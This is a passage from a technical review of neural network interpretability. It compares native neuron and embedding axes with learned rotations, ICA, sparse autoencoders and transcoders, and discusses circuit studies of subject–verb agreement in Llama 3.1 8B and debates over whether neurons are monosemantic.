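Brown and colleagues concluded that the choice of axes matters, but many choices work equally well. Khosla and Williams studied similar networks and reached a more positive conclusion about convergence, partly because they used a different baseline. Two trained networks can match each other less well than two untrained ones do, but still better than they would after a rotation.

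Random differences in a network's early layers may do much to determine which axes it ends up with. When Brown and colleagues gave two networks the same frozen first two blocks and trained the rest separately, the match between their later units increased significantly. They found this in a convolutional network and in a vision transformer, both of which have residual streams. The same experiment on language models could show whether the low match between the two Pythia models comes mainly from differences in their early layers.

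### Rotating before selecting a set

De Varda and colleagues match one dimension to each target, so their results do not show whether the counts of about 10 dimensions for fastText and 35 for BERT depend on the native axes. Testing this would require repeating the search for a small set of dimensions on rotated vectors.

The choice of probe would affect the outcome. The Gaussian probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues has a prior that assumes the dimensions are uncorrelated, which may be closer to the truth for one set of axes than for another. Each rotated coordinate is also a weighted sum of hundreds of native dimensions, so its values tend to be closer to a normal distribution. The probe might therefore fit the rotated vectors better and hide a real advantage of the native axes.

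Retraining a linear probe for every candidate set of dimensions avoids both problems. But a greedy search for 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions, run on the native axes and ten rotations, would require about 409,000 probes for one attribute in one language. Discarding the least promising dimensions first, as Gurnee and colleagues did with neurons, would make the search manageable if this step were repeated for each rotation.

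## New axes: rotated embeddings and sparse features compared with neurons

De Varda and colleagues found that the best learned rotation matched linguistic features far better than a model's native axes, the ones in which it stores its vectors. Researchers can therefore compute new axes. Some methods rotate the axes towards a labelled property, some rotate them without labels, and some replace them with a much larger set of directions. Several studies from 2026 returned to native units, but they examined MLP neurons rather than residual stream dimensions.

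### Rotating a property into one dimension

In *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* (2016), Rothe, Ebert and Schütze learned a rotation that moves the information about a property, such as sentiment, into a few chosen dimensions. Their method, Densifier, starts from words with known labels and forms pairs from them. It then looks for the orthogonal matrix $\mathbf{Q}$ that maximises

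$$\alpha\sum_{(v,w)\in D}\lVert \mathbf{P}\mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{e}_v-\mathbf{e}_w)\rVert\;-\;(1-\alpha)\sum_{(v,w)\in S}\lVert \mathbf{P}\mathbf{Q}(\mathbf{e}_v-\mathbf{e}_w)\rVert$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_v$ and $\mathbf{e}_w$ are the vectors of two words, and $\mathbf{P}$ keeps only the chosen dimensions. $D$ contains the pairs with different labels, such as "good" and "awful", and $S$ contains the pairs with the same label. The first sum rewards distance between positive and negative words in the chosen dimensions, and the second penalises distance between words with the same label. The constant $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two sums.

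Gradient descent would soon turn $\mathbf{Q}$ into a matrix that stretches the space. Densifier prevents this by replacing $\mathbf{Q}$ with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each step. Because $\mathbf{Q}$ stays orthogonal, the full vector keeps all its information.

One rotation can serve several properties if each has its own dimensions. Rothe and colleagues tested sentiment, concreteness and word frequency. They reported that a subspace with about a hundredth of the original dimensions lost no information useful for classifying the sentiment of tweets. In *Word Embedding Calculus in Meaningful Ultradense Subspaces* (2016), Rothe and Schütze also gave part of speech its own subspace.

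Dufter and Schütze simplified the method in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (2019). Their version, DensRay, uses squared distances, so it needs no gradient descent. For a single dimension with direction $\mathbf{q}$, it maximises $\mathbf{q}^\top\mathbf{A}\mathbf{q}$, where

$$\mathbf{A}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(v,w)\in D}\mathbf{d}_{vw}\mathbf{d}_{vw}^\top-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(v,w)\in S}\mathbf{d}_{vw}\mathbf{d}_{vw}^\top,\qquad \mathbf{d}_{vw}=\mathbf{e}_v-\mathbf{e}_w$$

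The solution is the eigenvector of $\mathbf{A}$ with the largest eigenvalue, which standard software computes directly. The other eigenvectors are the remaining axes of the rotation.

The earlier example of two tenses shows how this works. After the 45-degree turn, the averages for past and present differ by 2.83 on $u$ and by −2.83 on $v$, and each tense has a variance of 1 in every direction. The average over pairs with different tenses, the average over pairs with the same tense, and their difference are

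$$\begin{pmatrix}10&-8\\-8&10\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}8&-8\\-8&8\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of the result are 16 and 0. The eigenvector for 16 is $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, so the new coordinate is $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$. This is the original first axis and again classifies 97.7% of the verbs correctly.

When the two values are equally common, the variation within each value always cancels out of $\mathbf{A}$, so DensRay finds the line that joins the two averages. It therefore shares a weakness with Antverg and Belinkov's Probeless ranking. In the earlier example of an outlier that ranks above a more informative dimension, the DensRay coordinate would point mostly along the outlier. If the two dimensions are independent, this coordinate classifies 53% of verbs correctly, compared with 84% for the more informative dimension alone. Standardising the dimensions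 first would avoid this.

A rotation can place an axis along any direction a linear probe can find, so a successful supervised rotation does not show that the model localises the property. The direction also needs testing on held-out words, because in 300 dimensions some direction and threshold can separate almost any 301 words by their labels, even if the labels are random.

### Axes found without labels

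*Independent component analysis* (ICA) computes axes using only the distribution of the vectors. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira applied it to embeddings in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023).

The first step of ICA is *whitening*, which subtracts the average vector, rotates the axes until the coordinates are uncorrelated, and rescales each coordinate to a variance of 1. Whitening changes distances, so ICA as a whole is not a pure rotation. Whitening also does not determine the final axes, because the coordinates stay uncorrelated under any further rotation.

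ICA chooses the rotation whose coordinates have values as far from a normal distribution as possible. This tends to undo mixing, because a sum of independent quantities is usually closer to normal than the quantities themselves. Suppose several independent features each have one value for 5% of words and another value for the rest. Each feature then has an excess kurtosis of about 15. A coordinate that mixes two of them equally has an excess kurtosis of 7.5, and one that mixes 35 equally has only 0.4.

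ICA has trouble finding features whose values are close to normally distributed. If past and present verbs are equally common and their averages are only 1 standard deviation apart, the tense direction has an excess kurtosis of −0.08, close to the 0 of normally distributed noise. ICA should therefore find rare, strongly marked topics more easily than common, weakly marked grammatical attributes.

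Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on fastText embeddings for several languages and used translated words to match the resulting axes. Many axes had counterparts with similar meanings in the other languages. Axes from principal component analysis, which orders directions by how much the data vary along them, matched less well across languages. The team also found corresponding axes in contextual embeddings and in image models.

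The loss of a fastText model does not favour any orientation, so there is little reason to expect dimension 40 of an English model to match any single dimension of a separately trained Japanese model. Rotating either model's vectors would leave the ICA axes unchanged except for their order and signs. Interpretable axes can therefore exist and recur across languages even when no stored dimension lines up with them.

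The matching does not establish that the axes are universal, because the models all learned from text about many of the same subjects and the researchers chose the best-matching pairs from a large number of candidates. The comparison with principal components makes it unlikely that chance explains the whole result, but finding the same topics across languages is not evidence that tense or gender recurs too.

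### More features than dimensions

Rotating a 768-dimensional embedding still gives only 768 axes. That may be enough to give each feature its own axis, because a neuron can respond to several features without any superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of features that lie at right angles to one another but not along the neurons, which a rotation could place on separate axes. But if a model stores more features than it has dimensions, some must share axes after any rotation.

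A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover these features by learning a larger set of directions. For a model vector $\mathbf{x}$, it computes

$$\mathbf{f}=g\left(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}})+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\right),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{f}$ contains the feature activations, $g$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Each column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds back. A common training loss is

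$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i|f_i|$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features at zero for any one input. Researchers have used this method to split a layer of 512 MLP neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for legal language and Hebrew text.

Arora and colleagues list three faults of learned features, the first of which is reconstruction error. The difference $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is part of the model's computation, but no feature captures it. If it contains information about grammatical number, an analysis of the features alone will miss that information.

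The second fault is *feature splitting*, where a larger SAE divides one feature into several narrower ones. A feature for past-tense verbs might split into one for past-tense verbs of speech and another for past-tense verbs of motion. The number of features that encode tense then depends on the size of the SAE, so we can't use that number to measure how focal tense is in the model.

In *feature absorption*, a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose the vector for "went" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for past tense and one for the verb "go". Two separate features would reconstruct it with activations of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2. A single "went" feature pointing along the sum would need an activation of only 1.41. The single feature therefore has a lower penalty, and the past-tense feature stays at zero on "went" even though the model's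 vector still contains the tense.

### Two hundred neurons for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues compared SAE features with native units on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for the smallest *circuit*, a set of units that together produce the behaviour. Their four sentence templates range from "The parents" to sentences with a relative clause or a second noun before the verb. Each training sentence has a counterpart whose subject has the other grammatical number. They measured success by $m$, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form.

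To choose the units, the team first used integrated gradients, the method that Saki Norouzi and colleagues applied to parts of speech. In this version, the attribution of a unit $v$ is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(v)=\Delta v\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{v=v'+\frac{i}{n}\Delta v},\qquad \Delta v=v-v'$$

The earlier version increased each value from zero, whereas this one starts from $v'$, the unit's value in the counterpart sentence, and takes $n$ steps. A unit with the same value for singular and plural subjects scores zero.

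The team averaged these scores over 300 sentence pairs for each template and kept the $k$ units with the highest scores. They treated the same neuron at two word positions as two units. On 40 held-out pairs, they then measured two quantities:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

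$m(M)$ is the score of the intact model, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every unit set to its average. $m(C)$ is the score when only the units in the circuit keep their real values and the rest are set to their averages, and $m(\overline{C})$ is the score when only the units outside the circuit keep theirs. If the intact model scores 5, the fully ablated one 1, the circuit alone 4.6 and the model without the circuit 1.4, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0.

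Unlike probing, completeness tests for redundancy. If the model fails at agreement after ablating the circuit, the remaining units cannot immediately replace the circuit.

Circuit size depended on the choice of native unit. Circuits made of MLP activations (the values of the MLP neurons) were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs (the numbers the block adds to the residual stream). With integrated gradients, however, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE feature circuits.

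### A better attribution method

Arora and colleagues closed this gap with another attribution method, RelP. It multiplies $\Delta v$ by a gradient from a simplified copy of the model, in which linear functions replace the nonlinear ones. For example, Llama's MLPs use the function $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ rises from 0 to 1. RelP holds $\sigma(x)$ constant at its value for the current input.

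At $x=2$, the function's output is 1.76. Multiplying the input by the true gradient gives 2.18, which is too high. With $\sigma(2)$ fixed at 0.88, the same multiplication gives exactly 1.76. Where the network multiplies two values, RelP also assigns half the credit to each, to avoid counting their product twice. The total attribution then stays the same from one layer to the next.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is less than 0.05% of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and the share is smaller if any neuron was counted at more than one position. The team used the simplified model only to choose the neurons and ran all the ablations on the original. The neurons caught up with the SAEs because RelP improved the SAE results much less. The SAEs also had some advantage, because the team allowed a circuit to include the reconstruction error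 as an extra unit.

The circuits are small partly because of the task. Its sentences follow a few templates, and a model can solve most of them with one decision between singular and plural. Arora and colleagues also repeated the selection without counterpart sentences, measuring each neuron's contribution relative to zero, and the neuron circuits were again smaller than those built from the alternatives. They still consider a comprehensive circuit too large for a person to interpret easily.

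Circuit size also does not show what any one neuron represents. Some of the 200 neurons could detect plural nouns, others could detect the start of a relative clause, and others could raise the score of "are".

### Why the result does not extend to the residual stream

Arora and colleagues suggest that MLP activations give smaller circuits because they have a privileged basis, which the coordinates of an MLP's output lack.

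A calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose one MLP neuron carries a signal about number and adds it to the 4,096 dimensions of Llama's residual stream along a random direction. A circuit of MLP activations needs only that neuron. If later layers read the signal along the same direction, a circuit of output dimensions needs about 1,800 dimensions to preserve 90% of the signal, because it takes that many of the direction's largest components to make up 90% of its squared length.

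Real output directions need not be random, and Adam may concentrate some of them on particular axes. But de Varda and colleagues found that the residual stream's native axes had an advantage far too small to make its dimensions as useful as MLP neurons. The 200 neurons therefore do not support the older claim that 35 dimensions of BERT are special. The 2020 study tested a different kind of unit and measured what a probe could decode, not what the model used.

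### Transcoder features that copy neurons

A *transcoder* resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, asked how many of a transcoder's features are new and how many reproduce MLP neurons.

They studied models whose MLP neurons multiply a gate by a linear value. Because the linear value can be positive or negative, they counted each neuron as two possible features, one for each sign. They called a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its read and write directions both had a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the corresponding directions of the same neuron.

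In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up from 5.9% of the transcoder's features in the smallest model to 37.1% in the largest. They were active far more often than other features, so they accounted for 57.9% to 82.8% of all feature activations. The pattern was similar across 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, though neuron features were much rarer in early layers.

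The pair also trained transcoders twice from different random starting points and counted the features that appeared in both runs. The table shows the results for one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

| Features in the transcoder | Found in both runs | Neuron features | Neuron features found in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

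In each row, over 90% of the neuron features recurred in a second run, compared with about 9% of the other features in the smallest transcoder and about 1% in the largest. Many of the other features in this type of transcoder had also stayed close to their random starting directions, which would explain why they did not recur.

Another test compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for its neuron features alone, and 0.05 for its other features. Most of the transcoder's agreement with the MLP on this test therefore came from features that the model already had as neurons.

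One of the case studies is similar to Karpathy and colleagues' finding of a cell that tracked position within a line. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, eight transcoder features had a clear peak at some position in the line, and seven of them followed the response of a single neuron.

Transcoders still had some advantages. Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features when judged by their strongest activations, but less interpretable when judged over their whole activation range. Keeping only the most active neurons also reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than a transcoder did. These neurons kept the model's predictions closer to the original than a transcoder did, but only after Shabalin and Piotrowski trained an additional linear map to correct the output.

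Transcoder features had their clearest advantage over neurons on two-word phrases. In a test on 1,500 of these phrases, single neurons detected them with an average AUC of 0.988, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the context that activated each chosen neuron most almost never contained the phrase, while for transcoder features it did in 75.6% of cases. A unit can therefore score very well as a detector in a probing test and still respond mainly to something else. The same may be true of a single dimension that predicts tense.

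None of these tests covered a morphosyntactic attribute, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not study SAEs on the residual stream. Their results are a reason to compare learned features with MLP neurons first, but they do not justify trusting the native axes of an embedding.

### Neurons that change from one example to the next

Averaging a circuit over many sentences may hide differences between them. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how often the same units recur across examples of a task. They studied six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

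For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution. A task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of the examples. They measured *reuse*, the share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit. They also zeroed each circuit and compared the damage to its own task with the average damage to that task from zeroing the other tasks' circuits. The table gives the integrated gradients results first and the RelP results second.

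| Units | Median reuse | Extra damage from a task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6%, 78.4% | 0.7, 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9%, 4.5% | 29.4, 26.8 points |

Large components recurred reliably but were similarly important to most tasks, while neurons were task-specific but few recurred. In a model with 229,376 MLP neurons, about 23,000 are selected for each example. At 4% reuse, fewer than 1,000 of these belong to the task's circuit.

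This low reuse is compatible with the agreement circuit. For each example, Li and Subramani selected about 100 times as many neurons as the circuit's 200, and these must have included many with small, variable effects. Reuse also stayed low when they selected only 1% of neurons, but that is still more than ten times the size of the circuit. Arora and colleagues also tested their circuit on new sentences from the same templates, and such sentences resemble one another more than two science questions do. Measuring reuse on varied sentences with subject–verb agreement would show how far the 200 neurons generalise.

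The two attribution methods also produced largely different neuron circuits for the same task, with only 16% of the neurons in either circuit appearing in both. A list of "agreement neurons" may therefore partly reflect the method that produced it, as the earlier lists from probes did.

In Gemma 2 2B, task circuits made of SAE features were about as specific as those made of neurons and only slightly more consistent. SAE features may still be easier to describe than neurons.

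### Are neurons already clean?

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, makes a stronger claim for native units in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). In passages that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata argues that most neurons have one central concept and that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition.

His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes move its value in the opposite direction.

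He calls the general process *recursive generalisation*. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern and adds related ones during training. For example, a language neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". By this reasoning, a neuron that fits no grammatical label may still have a single role. Gurnee and colleagues' neuron that responds to most verbs but not to passives could be an example.

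In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function and about 7% have two related functions. He appears to count a neuron's positive and negative values as separate poles. He also re-examined GPT-2 XL, where his automated method had explained only 1.7% of the neurons in 2023. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500.

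As thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and different standards, so they don't show that the models improved. The GPT-2 XL comparison keeps the model the same, but the tools and the criterion for success changed. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic. Nanda also doubts that finding a neuron's main role guarantees a complete account of what it does.

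InceptionV1 itself provides contrary evidence. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to its early layers and found curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons, filling gaps in the known set. The SAEs also split some polysemantic neurons into more specific features. A network can therefore have many neurons with a clear main role and still represent other features in combinations of neurons.

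A looser standard also makes it easier to find a theme where none exists. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in BERT's random directions as often as in its dimensions. The audit therefore needs a similar control. It should use the same tools to describe random combinations of a layer's neurons, then test whether those descriptions predict activations on new text as well as descriptions of single neurons do. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper is still to come.
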